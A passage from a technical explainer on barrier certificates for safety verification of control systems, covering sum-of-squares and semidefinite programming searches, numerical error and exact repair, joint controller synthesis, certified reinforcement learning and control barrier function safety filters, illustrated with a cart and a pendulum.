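For p ≠ 0 and v close to zero, the first term outweighs the second and changes sign with v. The decrease condition therefore forces 2a = 0.4q, so B = q(0.2p² + v²) − c with q ≥ 0. On the initial disc, 0.2p² + v² reaches 0.25 at v = ±0.5, so c must be at least 0.25q. But the unsafe state p = 1, v = 0 requires c < 0.2q, so no c satisfies both conditions. An ellipse of this shape that contains the initial disc must extend to at least p = ±1.12, which is past the ends of the track.

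A term in pv tilts the ellipse. With the full template, constant multipliers s for the initial set and t for the unsafe set, and no multiplier for the domain, the Gram matrices split into single numbers and 2-by-2 blocks. A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix is positive semidefinite when its diagonal entries are nonnegative and their product is at least the square of the off-diagonal entry. The whole search is therefore for six numbers a, b, q, c, s and t, with s and t nonnegative, such that:

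- Initial set: s ≥ a, s ≥ q, (s − a)(s − q) ≥ b²/4 and c ≥ 0.25s.
- Unsafe set: a ≥ t, q ≥ 0, (a − t)q ≥ b²/4 and t ≥ c + ε.
- Decrease: b ≥ 0, 2q ≥ b and 0.2b(2q − b) ≥ (2a − b − 0.4q)²/4.

These few inequalities replace the infinite list. One solution is

B = 0.7p² + pv + v² − 0.4, with s = 1.4, t = 0.45 and ε = 0.05.

Anyone can check it by completing squares. For the initial set,

−B − 1.4(0.25 − p² − v²) = 0.7p² − pv + 0.4v² + 0.05 = 0.4(v − 1.25p)² + 0.075p² + 0.05.

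For the unsafe set,

B − 0.05 − 0.45(p² − 1) = 0.25p² + pv + v² = (0.5p + v)².

The Lie derivative is

(1.4p + v)v + (p + 2v)(−0.2p − v) = −0.2p² − v²,

so its negative is already a sum of squares, on the whole plane. The cart with the weaker pull is safe, and the region B ≤ 0 shows that it never gets further than about 0.94 from the centre.

Constant multipliers were enough here because B is quadratic and a single quadratic inequality describes each set. In that case the S-lemma, a classical result, guarantees that constant multipliers exist whenever the condition holds. In general the multipliers are polynomials whose degree must be chosen. Putinar's theorem (1993) covers bounded sets whose description includes an explicit bound on the state. If a polynomial is strictly positive on such a set, multipliers of some degree will prove it, but that degree may be far too high to compute with.

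### How the cost grows

For a polynomial of degree 2D in n variables, the list z contains every monomial of degree up to D. The Gram matrix has one row and one column for each of these monomials, so its side length is C(n + D, D), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The solver must also satisfy one equation for each coefficient of the polynomial.

| Variables | Degree | Side of the Gram matrix | Distinct entries | Equations |
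|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 120 | 70 |
| 16 | 4 | 153 | 11,781 | 4,845 |
| 16 | 8 | 4,845 | 11,739,435 | 735,471 |

The problem in the last row is too large for a standard solver. These solvers usually rely on interior-point methods, which store a matrix with one row and one column per equation. Here that matrix would take about 4.3 terabytes.

The relevant degree is that of the highest-degree expression in the constraints, which is often higher than the degree of B. If B has degree 4 and the vector field has degree 3, the Lie derivative has degree 6. For a discrete-time system whose update map has degree 3, B evaluated at the next state would have degree 12.

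Software does the conversion. Papachristodoulou and Prajna describe SOSTOOLS, a free MATLAB toolbox that takes constraints on polynomials, writes the SDP, calls a solver and translates the answer back. *PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024) presents a more recent Python tool specific to barrier certificates. The user enters the dynamics and box-shaped sets, and the tool tries certificates of degree 2, 4, 6 and so on in parallel. For a system without randomness, it stops at the first success. It requires B to be at most γ on the initial set and at least a larger number λ on the unsafe set, so the gap λ − γ plays the role of ε.

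The three compared PRoTECT with FOSSIL, a tool that proposes a candidate, has a second solver search for counterexamples, and repeats. These are the times on one desktop computer, with PRoTECT running without parallelism:

| System | Variables | PRoTECT (seconds) | FOSSIL (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable test | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| hi-ord₄ | 4 | 1.30 | 27.5 |
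| hi-ord₆ | 6 | 17.0 | 11.6 |
| hi-ord₈ | 8 | 172 | 21.3 |

PRoTECT takes more than 130 times as long with eight variables as with four. Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei attribute this to the growing number of multipliers. Each set that is an eight-dimensional box needs eight multipliers, and by default each multiplier has the same degree as B. FOSSIL scales better on these examples, but its loop is not guaranteed to finish.

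SOS methods can handle larger models with effort. *Safety Verification of Controlled Advanced Life Support System Using Barrier Certificates* (2005) applied them to the NASA life support model to show that carbon dioxide and oxygen stay within acceptable limits. The model has ten continuous variables, so a degree-4 polynomial in them has a 66-by-66 Gram matrix.

### Linear programs and sparse methods

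A *linear program*, in which all constraints are linear inequalities, can be solved at much larger sizes than an SDP. One way to get a linear program is to require the Gram matrix to be *diagonally dominant*, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every symmetric matrix that meets this stricter condition is positive semidefinite, and linear inequalities can express the condition.

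The certificate for the weaker cart fails this test. The matrix for its initial set has a row with 0.4 on the diagonal and −0.5 beside it. But the function

B = 0.9p² + pv + v² − 0.38

passes, with multipliers 1.5 and 0.4 and ε = 0.02. The test is strict, though. With these coefficients on p², pv and v², any constant from about 0.363 up to 0.65 would make B a valid certificate, and the linear program accepts only those from 0.375 up to 0.4. On a harder problem the whole range could disappear.

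Another family of linear programs uses no Gram matrices. On the interval from −1 to 1, both 1 − x and 1 + x are nonnegative, so any sum of their products with nonnegative weights is also nonnegative there. The weights are the unknowns, and matching coefficients gives linear equations in them. *Bernstein polynomials* are products of this kind for a box, scaled in a standard way. A polynomial is nonnegative on the box if all its coefficients in the Bernstein basis are nonnegative.

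These methods have trouble at equilibria, where the Lie derivative of any B is zero. Every product of 1 − x and 1 + x is positive at x = 0, so no combination of them with nonnegative coefficients can equal x², which is zero there. For the same reason, if the equilibrium lies inside the box, as the cart's does, such a linear program can prove the whole-domain condition only in the useless case where the Lie derivative is zero everywhere. One remedy is to split the box so that the equilibrium is at a corner. Another is to use the exponential form with a negative λ, because λB − LB is then strictly positive at an equilibrium where B is negative.

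The number of Bernstein coefficients also grows quickly, reaching 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, for a polynomial with degree up to 4 in each of 16 variables. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, timed several tools on proving fixed polynomials positive. On one of degree 4 in eight variables, a Bernstein-based tool took 131 seconds. Their SDP-based method took 38 seconds inside a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, and 1 second outside it. These tools checked given polynomials rather than searching for B, but the results suggest that avoiding SDPs does not always save time.

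*Sparse* methods keep the SDP and exploit structure in the system. Suppose that 16 variables form a chain and that each expression in the constraints is a sum of terms of degree at most 4, each involving only four neighbouring variables. The designer can then look for a separate sum of squares for each group of four neighbours, which replaces one 153-by-153 Gram matrix with 13 matrices of size 15-by-15. The template for B has to preserve the pattern, and some sums of squares do not split this way, so the method may miss certificates. Symmetry also helps, and is why the cart's 3-by-3 Gram matrices split into a single number and a 2-by-2 block. Papachristodoulou and Prajna point out that using such structure also makes the SDP better behaved numerically.

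### Why the solver's answer is not yet a proof

SDP solvers compute with rounded numbers and stop when the answer is close enough. Martin-Dorel and Roux explain that most solvers start from a positive semidefinite matrix that violates the equations and reduce the violation, typically to around 10⁻⁸. The final matrix Q is therefore a Gram matrix of a polynomial very close to the one in the constraint. This nearby polynomial is a sum of squares, but the polynomial in the constraint may not be.

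The cart's certificate is vulnerable to such errors. Its unsafe constraint reduces to 0.25p² + pv + v², a single perfect square. If the solver returns b = 1.00000001 and every other value is exact, this becomes 0.25p² + 1.00000001pv + v², which is −0.00000002 at p = 2, v = −1. The identity then proves nothing, even though B is still a valid certificate.

Sometimes the computed certificate is wrong. When Dai and colleagues ran SOSTOOLS on one of their examples, it reported success with no numerical problems, but their plot showed the system crossing the supposed barrier towards the unsafe set. In their experience, larger matrices and higher-degree templates make such errors more likely.

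Roux (2022), in slides for a talk with the same title as the 2017 paper, gives an example that is easy to check by hand. A program starts with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5² and repeats two assignments: x₁ becomes x₁x₂, and then x₂ becomes −x₁. An optimiser returned the supposed invariant

1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 0.0000005(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) ≥ 0.

From the starting point x₁ = x₂ = √1.125, which the initial condition permits, three passes bring x₁ to about −1.6 and x₂ to about 1.6. The left side is then about −2.6, but the optimiser gave no warning.

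Besides rounding, the causes Roux lists are early stopping, poorly scaled problems and the absence of a *strictly feasible* solution, meaning one whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues. Without such a solution, every exact answer lies on the edge of the permitted region, and an arbitrarily small error can push it out. Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, argues that turning polynomial inequalities into SDPs generally produces problems of this kind.

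Barrier certificates have this problem whenever the domain contains an equilibrium. The Lie derivative is zero there, so in the whole-domain version the quadratic form defined by the Gram matrix of constraint 3 must be zero for the vector of monomials at that point. This is impossible if all the matrix's eigenvalues are positive. For the cart, leaving the monomial 1 out of the list for this constraint is enough to avoid the problem, since all the other monomials are zero at the centre. The exponential form with a negative λ also avoids it.

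### Repairing the answer

The cheapest repair is to leave some slack and prove that it exceeds the error. For the cart, lowering t to 0.44 and ε to 0.02 turns the unsafe constraint into

0.26p² + pv + v² + 0.02 = (0.5p + v)² + 0.01p² + 0.02.

The smallest eigenvalue of its Gram matrix is now about 0.008, far more than an error of 10⁻⁸ can use up.

Martin-Dorel and Roux turn this into a general test. Let δ be the largest difference between a coefficient of the intended polynomial and the matching coefficient of zᵀQz. The intended polynomial then has a Gram matrix Q + E, where no entry of E exceeds δ in absolute value. If Q is m × m, adding E lowers each eigenvalue by at most mδ. So if Q − mδI is positive semidefinite, the intended polynomial is a sum of squares.

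To test that, the computer attempts a *Cholesky decomposition*, which writes a matrix as RᵀR and fails if it requires the square root of a negative number. This calculation also introduces rounding errors, but a theorem bounds them, and subtracting a further tiny amount from the diagonal accounts for them. The test takes time that grows only with the cube of m, so it normally adds little to the solver's running time.

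They also proved the test correct in the proof assistant Coq. Running the test in Coq made the whole process roughly ten to fifty times slower, mainly because Coq had to emulate floating-point arithmetic. Even so, the Coq version proved a degree-12 polynomial inequality in four variables in 502 seconds. The other tools in their comparison either could not handle the problem or found no proof within 15 minutes.

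The test can't prove an inequality that holds with no margin. For that one needs exact arithmetic. Peyrl and Parrilo (2008), in *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, showed how to turn a numerical decomposition into an exact one made of fractions. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation*, apply the idea to barrier certificates:

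1. Solve the SDP numerically.
2. Round the coefficients of B to fractions with a common denominator below a chosen limit, and round the multipliers to exact sums of squares.
3. Keep these fixed, solve for the remaining Gram matrices and refine them.
4. Move each refined matrix to a nearby rational one that satisfies the equations exactly.
5. Check in exact arithmetic that the result is positive semidefinite.

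If the refined matrix has only positive eigenvalues, step 4 can use the nearest matrix that satisfies the equations, found by solving a least-squares problem. For step 5, *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Bilinear SOS Representation* (2012) uses a variant of the Cholesky decomposition without square roots, so all numbers remain rational.

Lin and colleagues give an example of a system with two variables and a quadratic vector field. They raised the degree of the template one at a time, and the solver first succeeded at degree 4. The coefficients of x⁴ and y⁴ were only about 10⁻⁶. Rounding to fractions with denominators up to 1,000 removed these terms and turned the constant −4.3296, for example, into −4113/950. The resulting exact certificate has degree 3, so the solver had evidently missed it when the template had degree 3. Numerical error can therefore make a solver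 miss a valid certificate as well as return an invalid one.

Rounding fails when an SDP has solutions but none with all-rational entries, and Lin and colleagues note that it is hard to know in advance whether a rational certificate exists. Matrices with a zero eigenvalue are the main practical obstacle, because rounding can easily make that eigenvalue negative. *Facial reduction for exact polynomial sum of squares decompositions* (2018) addresses this case by removing directions in which every solution must be zero, which shrinks the problem much as dropping the monomial 1 did for the cart. *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (Cifuentes, Kahle and Parrilo, 2020) provides a package for the algebra system Macaulay2 that produces rational decompositions, so users don't have to program these steps.

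The solver's polynomials can also be checked for nonnegativity by exact symbolic methods, without a Gram matrix. Dai and colleagues use an improved version of *cylindrical algebraic decomposition*, which divides the space into finitely many cells on which the polynomial's sign is constant and tests one point in each. The worst-case time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, but their tool finishes in seconds for degrees up to 6 and fewer than five variables.

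The floating-point test scales best but needs a margin. Exact methods can prove inequalities that hold with equality somewhere, but the fractions may become very large. In Martin-Dorel and Roux's comparison, a tool based on rational arithmetic solved a few problems that their own method could not, and their method solved several that no other tool could. With either kind of repair, a reader can check the certificate without trusting the SDP solver.

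### Dynamics that are not polynomial

Sums of squares require polynomials, but many systems contain sines, fractions or exponentials. Papachristodoulou and Prajna handle these by introducing new variables. A damped pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω obeys θ′ = ω and ω′ = −sin θ − ω. Let s = sin θ and c = cos θ. Then

s′ = cω, c′ = −sω, ω′ = −s − ω,

which is polynomial, with the additional equation s² + c² = 1. The equation gets a multiplier too, and this one may be any polynomial, positive or negative, since it multiplies something that is zero at every real state of the pendulum.

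Suppose the pendulum starts with c ≥ 0.9 and |ω| ≤ 0.5, and that it must never swing up to the horizontal, where c = 0. The function

B = ½ω² − c + 0.5

is at most −0.275 on the initial set and at least 0.5 wherever c ≤ 0. Its Lie derivative is ω(−s − ω) + sω = −ω², so the pendulum is safe.

A fraction w = 1/(1 + x) works similarly, with the equation w(1 + x) = 1. Exponentials are less convenient because no polynomial equation relates w = eˣ to x, although w′ = wx′ is polynomial when x′ is. The certificate must then also cover pairs (x, w) that never occur, which can make it harder to find.

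The alternative is to approximate sin θ with θ − θ³/6, which is off by at most 1/120 for |θ| ≤ 1. One can replace sin θ with θ − θ³/6 + d and treat d as a disturbance with |d| ≤ 1/120. A certificate that holds for every such disturbance also covers the true pendulum, as long as θ stays between −1 and 1.

Recasting can also express neural networks. Many networks are built from units that output y = max(0, x), which is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. But each unit adds a variable. If a network with 100 of these units controlled the cart, the problem would have 102 variables, and a constraint of degree 4 would need a 5,356 × 5,356 Gram matrix.

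## Searching for the controller and the certificate together

When the controller is unknown too, its parameters join the coefficients of B and the multipliers as unknowns in the sum-of-squares (SOS) problem. Let u_θ be a controller with parameters θ, such as the cart's two gains, and let J(θ) measure its performance. The designer wants to maximise J(θ) subject to the following being sums of squares:

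1. −B − σ₀g₀
2. B − ε − σᵤgᵤ
3. λB − L_θB − σ_D g_D

Here L_θB is the Lie derivative of B when u_θ controls the system, and the multipliers σ must be sums of squares, as before. Setting λ = 0 gives the whole-domain version of the third condition. If the motor has a force limit u_max, the controller must also respect it wherever B ≤ 0. The upper limit holds there if u_max − u_θ + μB is a sum of squares for some SOS multiplier μ.

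The first two constraints don't involve the controller, so they are still linear in the unknowns. The third is not, because the Lie derivative multiplies the gradient of B, which has unknown coefficients, by a vector field with unknown gains. Such constraints are called *bilinear* because they contain products of two unknowns and become linear only when one unknown in each product is fixed. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes the search for a barrier function as NP-hard, citing these bilinear constraints.

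### The weakest pull that keeps the cart safe

Suppose the designer wants the cart's motor to pull towards the centre as weakly as possible, so the objective is to minimise k₁ in u = −k₁p − k₂v. Take the template B = p² + qv² − c. The Lie derivative is

2pv + 2qv(−k₁p − k₂v) = 2(1 − qk₁)pv − 2qk₂v²,

which contains the products qk₁ and qk₂. With k₂ = 1 and c = 0.5, both k₁ = 1, q = 1 and k₁ = 0.5, q = 2 satisfy all the conditions. Their average, k₁ = 0.75 and q = 1.5, does not, because the Lie derivative is then −0.25pv − 3v², which is positive at p = 0.5, v = −0.01. The set of solutions is therefore not convex.

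This problem is small enough to solve by hand. As with the weaker cart in the previous section, the decrease condition forces the coefficient of pv to be zero, which gives q = 1/k₁. When k₁ ≤ 1, p² + qv² has a maximum of 0.25q on the initial disc, so c must be at least 0.25/k₁. The unsafe state p = 1, v = 0 requires c < 1. Together these give k₁ > 0.25. With a margin of ε on the unsafe set, the smallest gain is 0.25/(1 − ε).

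But the previous section certified a cart with k₁ = 0.2, using a template with a term in pv. With that term, the designer can go all the way to k₁ = 0. If k₂ = 2, the function

B = p² + pv + v² − 0.5

has the Lie derivative −3v². It is at most −0.125 on the initial disc and at least 0.25 on the unsafe set, so braking alone keeps the cart on the track. A negative k₁ would push the cart away from the centre, and a cart released at rest from p = 0.5 would run off the end. Zero is therefore the true minimum, and the limit of 0.25 came from the template. An "optimal" controller from a joint search is optimal only among those that the chosen template can certify.

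### Alternating between the unknowns

The third constraint is linear in the gains when B is fixed, and linear in B when the gains and λ are fixed. The usual method is to solve for one group of unknowns, hold the result fixed, solve for the other group, and repeat. Each step is an ordinary semidefinite program (SDP).

In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie used alternation for the three-variable system whose controller switches on and off. The controller was fixed, but the problem was difficult because it contained the product λB, with both λ and B unknown. Solving for B, then λ, then B again raised the disturbance they could cover from ±0.005 to ±0.625 to ±1. They warn that the iteration can converge to a local optimum.

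The cart shows how this happens. If alternation starts from k₁ = 1 with the template p² + qv² − c, then q must be 1, which in turn requires k₁ = 1. Neither step can change anything, although every k₁ above 0.25 has a certificate. Moving to another k₁ would require changing q at the same time, which alternation does not allow.

With the richer template, the outcome depends on which certificate the solver returns. Both p² + v² − 0.5 and p² + pv + v² − 0.5 are valid for the gains k₁ = k₂ = 1, but the first keeps k₁ at 1 in the next step, while the second allows that step to go straight to k₁ = 0, k₂ = 2. Asking the solver for a certificate with as much slack as possible helps. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, do this by choosing the analytic centre, a point well inside all the constraints.

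Alternation can still produce useful results. In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) applied alternation to a turning vehicle with five state variables and a flying robot with six, both with input limits and a round obstacle to avoid. They treated sines and cosines as extra variables, as in the pendulum example, and searched for certificates of degree 4 and controllers of degree 2. They also required each new certified region to contain the previous one. The vehicle's region grew to 55.9% of the sampled states after 29 rounds and 6 minutes. The flying robot's region reached 56.0%, but took 161 rounds and almost two hours.

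Replacing sines and cosines with polynomial approximations on 16 separate angle ranges gave smaller regions, 51.1% and 51.9%, and took longer. Chaubey and colleagues also cite a report that FOSSIL 2.0, which uses a different method to search for a controller and certificate, did not finish on either system within 10,000 seconds.

Alternation needs a starting point that already satisfies the constraints. It is also harder to use in discrete time, where the controller determines the next state and the condition evaluates B at that state. If B has degree 4, the gains can appear to the fourth power. Chaubey and colleagues point out that fixing B therefore generally does not make the problem convex.

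Another option is to change both groups of unknowns at once, but only slightly. If q and k₁ change by small amounts δq and δk, their product changes by q·δk + k₁·δq + δq·δk. Only the last term is nonlinear in the changes, and it is small. *Consensus-Based Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis* (2026) describes a method that replaces such terms with a convex upper bound, solves the resulting problem, and repeats from the new point. Because the bound never underestimates these terms, every solution also satisfies the original constraint. The method needs a starting point that satisfies the constraint strictly, and the cart has no such point without the pv term.

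### Removing the products

For linear systems, a change of variables removes the products altogether. Let x′ = Ax + Gu, where A and G are known matrices, and let the controller be u = Kx. Take the certificate B = xᵀPx − 1, so the certified region is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. B never increases if the matrix

P(A + GK) + (A + GK)ᵀP

has no positive eigenvalue. This matrix contains the product PGK. Now let Q be the inverse of P and let Y = KQ. Multiplying the matrix by Q on both sides gives

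AQ + QAᵀ + GY + YᵀGᵀ,

which is linear in Q and Y and has no positive eigenvalue exactly when the original has none. After solving for Q and Y, the designer recovers the controller as K = YQ⁻¹.

The other conditions on the cart are also convex in these variables:

- The ellipse lies strictly between the ends of the track if Q₁₁ < 1.
- It contains the initial disc if Q − 0.25I has no negative eigenvalue.
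- The force stays within ±u_max on the ellipse if the matrix with rows (u_max², Y) and (Yᵀ, Q) has no negative eigenvalue.

Without the pv term, Q is a diagonal matrix with entries r and t, and the decrease condition gives k₁ = t/r. Since r must be below 1 and t at least 0.25, k₁ must exceed 0.25, as before. This time a solver can find the limit without getting stuck, because "k₁ is at most κ" is the linear constraint t ≤ κr for any fixed number κ. With the pv term, k₁ depends on Q and Y in a more complicated way, so a limit on it is no longer linear, though a limit on the force is still convex. The change of variables therefore works for some performance measures but not others.

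The same idea extends to polynomial systems x′ = A(x)x + G(x)u, as long as Q is constant. Y may then be a matrix of polynomials in x, and the eigenvalue condition must hold at every state, which SOS methods can enforce. Suppose the cart had an additional outward force of p³. Choosing Y = (−t − rp², 0) with a diagonal Q gives u = −(t/r)p − p³, which cancels the extra force. But the certificate is still an ellipse centred on the origin, which may be too simple for an unsafe set with an awkward shape.

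*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* describes an earlier method that finds the largest such ellipse under an input limit and switches between several controller-barrier pairs. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) applies convex optimisation to uncertain systems in discrete time.

One can also avoid the products by not searching for a controller formula. Chaubey and colleagues tested a method that picks one constant input from a finite list, fixes λ, and searches only for B, which is a convex problem. One constant input rarely suffices, so the method builds a collection of barriers, each with its own input. Each new barrier has to satisfy the decrease condition only at states that the earlier ones do not cover. With 1,000 sample states to guide the search, seven barriers for the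 vehicle and six for the flying robot covered more than 99% of the test states, and the solver needed 12 and 26 seconds respectively. These percentages come from a separate experiment, so they are not directly comparable with the 56% from alternation, but the difference in computing time is large.

Other methods keep the products and look for a global optimum. *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assigns each candidate B a margin, which is the rate at which the best allowed input can push the state back inside under the worst disturbance, at the worst point of the boundary. A candidate is valid if its margin is at least zero. The method computes lower bounds on this margin that are polynomials in the unknown coefficients, then maximises them. As the degree of the polynomials rises, the result converges to the true optimum.

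They tested this on a controlled van der Pol oscillator with a disturbance of at most 0.1 and found elliptical certificates. Raising the order of the approximation from 3 to 4 increased the best proven margin from 0.24 to 1.06. The method doesn't show whether it has reached the optimum, so a failed search does not prove that the template contains no certificate. The SDPs also restrict it to systems with few variables. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) similarly relaxes a joint search over controller parameters and worst-case states into a convex SOS problem, for systems with random behaviour.

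Language models can guess the barrier and the controller together. The prompt in *BarrierBench* requires both as explicit formulas with numerical coefficients. Once both are fixed, the products of unknowns disappear, and checking the guess with SOS methods is a convex problem.

### Using a failed proof to improve the controller

In *reinforcement learning*, a program improves a controller by trying it out and adjusting it to earn more reward. The simplest way to certify the controller is to search for a certificate after training. But if the search fails, the designer learns only that it failed, and the next round of training may be no better.

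*Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) measures how badly the search for a certificate fails and uses this measure in training. It writes the problem on two levels. The lower level takes the current controller and solves a relaxed SOS problem, which allows each coefficient equation between polynomials and Gram matrices to be off by at most c, and minimises c. If the minimum, c\*(θ), is zero, the controller has a certificate.

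The upper level adjusts the controller parameters θ to maximise

E[V(θ)] − ρ·c\*(θ)²,

where E[V(θ)] is the expected total reward and ρ is a penalty weight. Later rewards count for less in this total. The lower-level problem is convex, and the chain rule can be carried through the solver to give the gradient of c\* with respect to θ. Each update moves θ by a small multiple of

∇E[V] − 2ρc\*·∇c\*.

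The first term improves performance and the second moves the controller towards one that has a certificate. The algorithm gradually raises ρ and stops when c\* = 0. It also estimates unknown constants in the model from the observed motion. During training, a *shield* stops any run that could enter the unsafe set at the next step.

The unsafe-set constraint printed in the paper omits the ε. B = 0 then satisfies the constraints for every controller, so c\* is always zero and its gradient is uninformative. The reported barriers are not zero everywhere, so the experiments presumably avoided this problem, but anyone reimplementing the method should restore the ε. Even with the ε restored, B = 0 satisfies the relaxed constraints with c = ε, so c\* cannot exceed ε. If ε is close to the solver's rounding error, a failed search can therefore look like a success, so ε = 1 is a safer choice. The paper's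 alternative linear-programming version avoids the omission by using a strict inequality, but it reverses the sign of B.

Wang and colleagues tested four systems. They compared their method with a reinforcement-learning baseline and searched for a certificate at every iteration of its training. The table gives the degrees of the certificates, with Lyapunov functions proving stability and barriers proving safety:

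| System | State variables | SDP version | Linear-program version | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Prajna–Jadbabaie example | 2 | Barrier, 2 | Barrier, 2 | Unsafe |
| Pendulum | 2 | Lyapunov, 2 | Lyapunov, 2 | None found |
| Lane keeping | 4 | Lyapunov, 2; barrier, 4 | Lyapunov, 2; barrier, 6 | Lyapunov, 2; no barrier found |
| Attitude control | 6 | Lyapunov, 2 | Lyapunov, 2 | None found |

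Barrier certificates were tested on only two of the four systems, and the larger of those two had four variables. The first had the dynamics x₁′ = α₁x₂ and x₂′ = α₂x₁³ + u, with both constants unknown. After 100 iterations, the baseline's controller still let the system enter the unsafe region.

For the lane-keeping barrier, each iteration took 2.6 seconds with semidefinite programs (SDPs) and 14.8 seconds with linear programs, which needed a certificate of higher degree. For attitude control, a larger system, the linear programs finished with certificates of degrees 5 and 6, while the SDPs timed out. At degree 6, the linear programs had 4,849 variables, compared with 26,502 for the SDP.

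The method may also fail to find a certificate. Under standard assumptions about the step size, Wang and colleagues prove that it reaches a stationary point, where the combined gradient is zero. But c\* may still be positive there, because the gradients for reward and certification can cancel. They also prove that the limit is a true optimum with c\* = 0 if ρ grows without bound and each update finds the exact global maximum, which gradient steps do not guarantee.

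When the method succeeds, the proof applies to the model with the estimated constants. The estimates converged to the true values in the experiments, but convergence is not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the estimation error as a disturbance if a bound on it is known.

### Hard constraints and expected costs

The baseline for the safety tests used a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a common framework for safe reinforcement learning. It maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and the limit is 0.01, the controller may crash in up to one run in a hundred. Wang and colleagues call this a *soft* constraint because the system may still enter the unsafe region. A barrier certificate imposes a *hard* constraint, under which no run of the model from the initial set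 may enter the unsafe region.

If the reward includes a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour, a controller can score higher by taking risks. Suppose a crash subtracts 100 points and a faster route adds 2. A controller that maximises expected reward then takes the faster route whenever it raises the probability of a crash by less than 2 percentage points. Raising the penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

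Wang and colleagues also use a penalty during training, so an intermediate controller may be unsafe. But their penalty measures the error in a proof that covers every starting state, and they accept a controller only when that error is zero. A low average penalty over simulated runs does not provide such a proof.

With a soft constraint, the designer can estimate the expected cost from runs alone, without a polynomial model, and can still set a sensible limit when random disturbances make zero risk impossible. A hard guarantee requires a model and bounds on the disturbances, and it holds only while the real system stays within them.

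A shield that checks only the next step does not guarantee lasting safety, because a fast cart near the end of the track may be safe at the next step but impossible to stop in time. Each check has to ensure that a safe action will still be available later.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* provides such a check. B is a control barrier function if, at every state with B ≤ 0, at least one allowed input u satisfies

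B′(x, u) ≤ −αB(x),

where B′(x, u) is the rate of change of B under that input and α is a positive number. This is the exponential form with λ = −α, except that the input is no longer given by a formula. Chun and colleagues state the standard theorem: any locally Lipschitz controller that always picks such an input keeps the system in the region B ≤ 0.

This separates safety from performance. An engineer can keep an existing controller, even a neural network, and add a *safety filter* that changes its action only when necessary. At each moment the filter solves a small *quadratic program*, which minimises a quadratic function subject to linear constraints:

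minimise (u − u_nom)² subject to B′(x, u) ≤ −αB(x) and the limits on u.

Here u_nom is the action the existing controller proposes. For many physical systems, including the cart, the motion depends linearly on the input, so the constraints on u are linear.

As the first section showed, the cart's motor can always hold B = p² + v² − 0.25 constant under a force limit of 0.5, so this B is a control barrier function. B changes at the rate 2v(p + u). Let α = 1 and suppose the existing controller always pushes right with full force, u_nom = 0.5. At p = 0 and v = 0.1, the condition allows any force up to 1.2, so the filter changes nothing. At p = 0.3 and v = 0.3, the condition allows at most −0.18, so the filter makes the cart brake.

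The function B must still be found, and input limits make the search difficult. One approach is to search for B and a polynomial controller together, as in the alternation above. The controller then only proves that a suitable input exists. Chaubey and colleagues never run theirs on the robot, because the quadratic program chooses the actual input.

In *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints*, Dai and Permenter (2022) avoid the polynomial controller. SOS methods are good at proving statements about all states, but the claim that some allowed input works is awkward to express. They therefore use the contrapositive, requiring that every state where no allowed input works lies outside the certified region. If the allowed inputs form a polytope and B′ is linear in u, it is enough to check the corners of the polytope, because if any input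 works, some corner does too.

The cart's polytope has two corners, u = 0.5 and u = −0.5. Checking them is enough to rule out p² + v² − 0.5, the function that failed under this force limit in the first section. At p = 0.7 and v = 0.1, its rate of change is positive at both corners, 0.24 at u = 0.5 and 0.04 at u = −0.5.

For a given B, this check is a convex problem. Searching for B still requires alternation, because the multipliers now multiply B′. The advantage is that the result does not depend on a polynomial controller being good enough. Kang and colleagues note that the best input often jumps from one limit to the other, which no polynomial can do. On a two-variable stability problem, Dai and Permenter certified a larger region with their method than with polynomial controllers of any degree they tried. The drawback is that the number of corners doubles with each added input that has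 its own upper and lower limits.

Chun and colleagues start from a small region known to be safe under a simple backup controller, such as full braking. They then search for a larger region from which a polynomial controller can bring the system into the small one within a fixed time, without violating the safety or input limits. The larger region becomes the new backup region. They tested this on a system like the cart, with |u| ≤ 1, and on a quadrotor model with four state variables. In both cases the certified region grew noticeably, and the original controller acted for longer before the filter intervened. In the quadrotor test they replaced the sine of the roll angle with a cubic polynomial and did not account for the approximation error in the proof.

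Filters can also work during training. In *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control*, Huang, Li and Han (2022) add a correction to each action of a reinforcement-learning controller for a pendulum that must stay within 1 radian of upright. They compute the correction with an SOS problem, alternating between solving for the multiplier and solving for the control action. Their condition is stricter than the usual one because B may not rise anywhere in the safe region. They estimate part of the dynamics from data, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

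A real filter runs on a digital computer, which updates the input at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between. The condition may hold at each update but fail between updates. Chaubey and colleagues therefore tighten it to

B′(x, u) ≤ −αB(x) − ηT/2,

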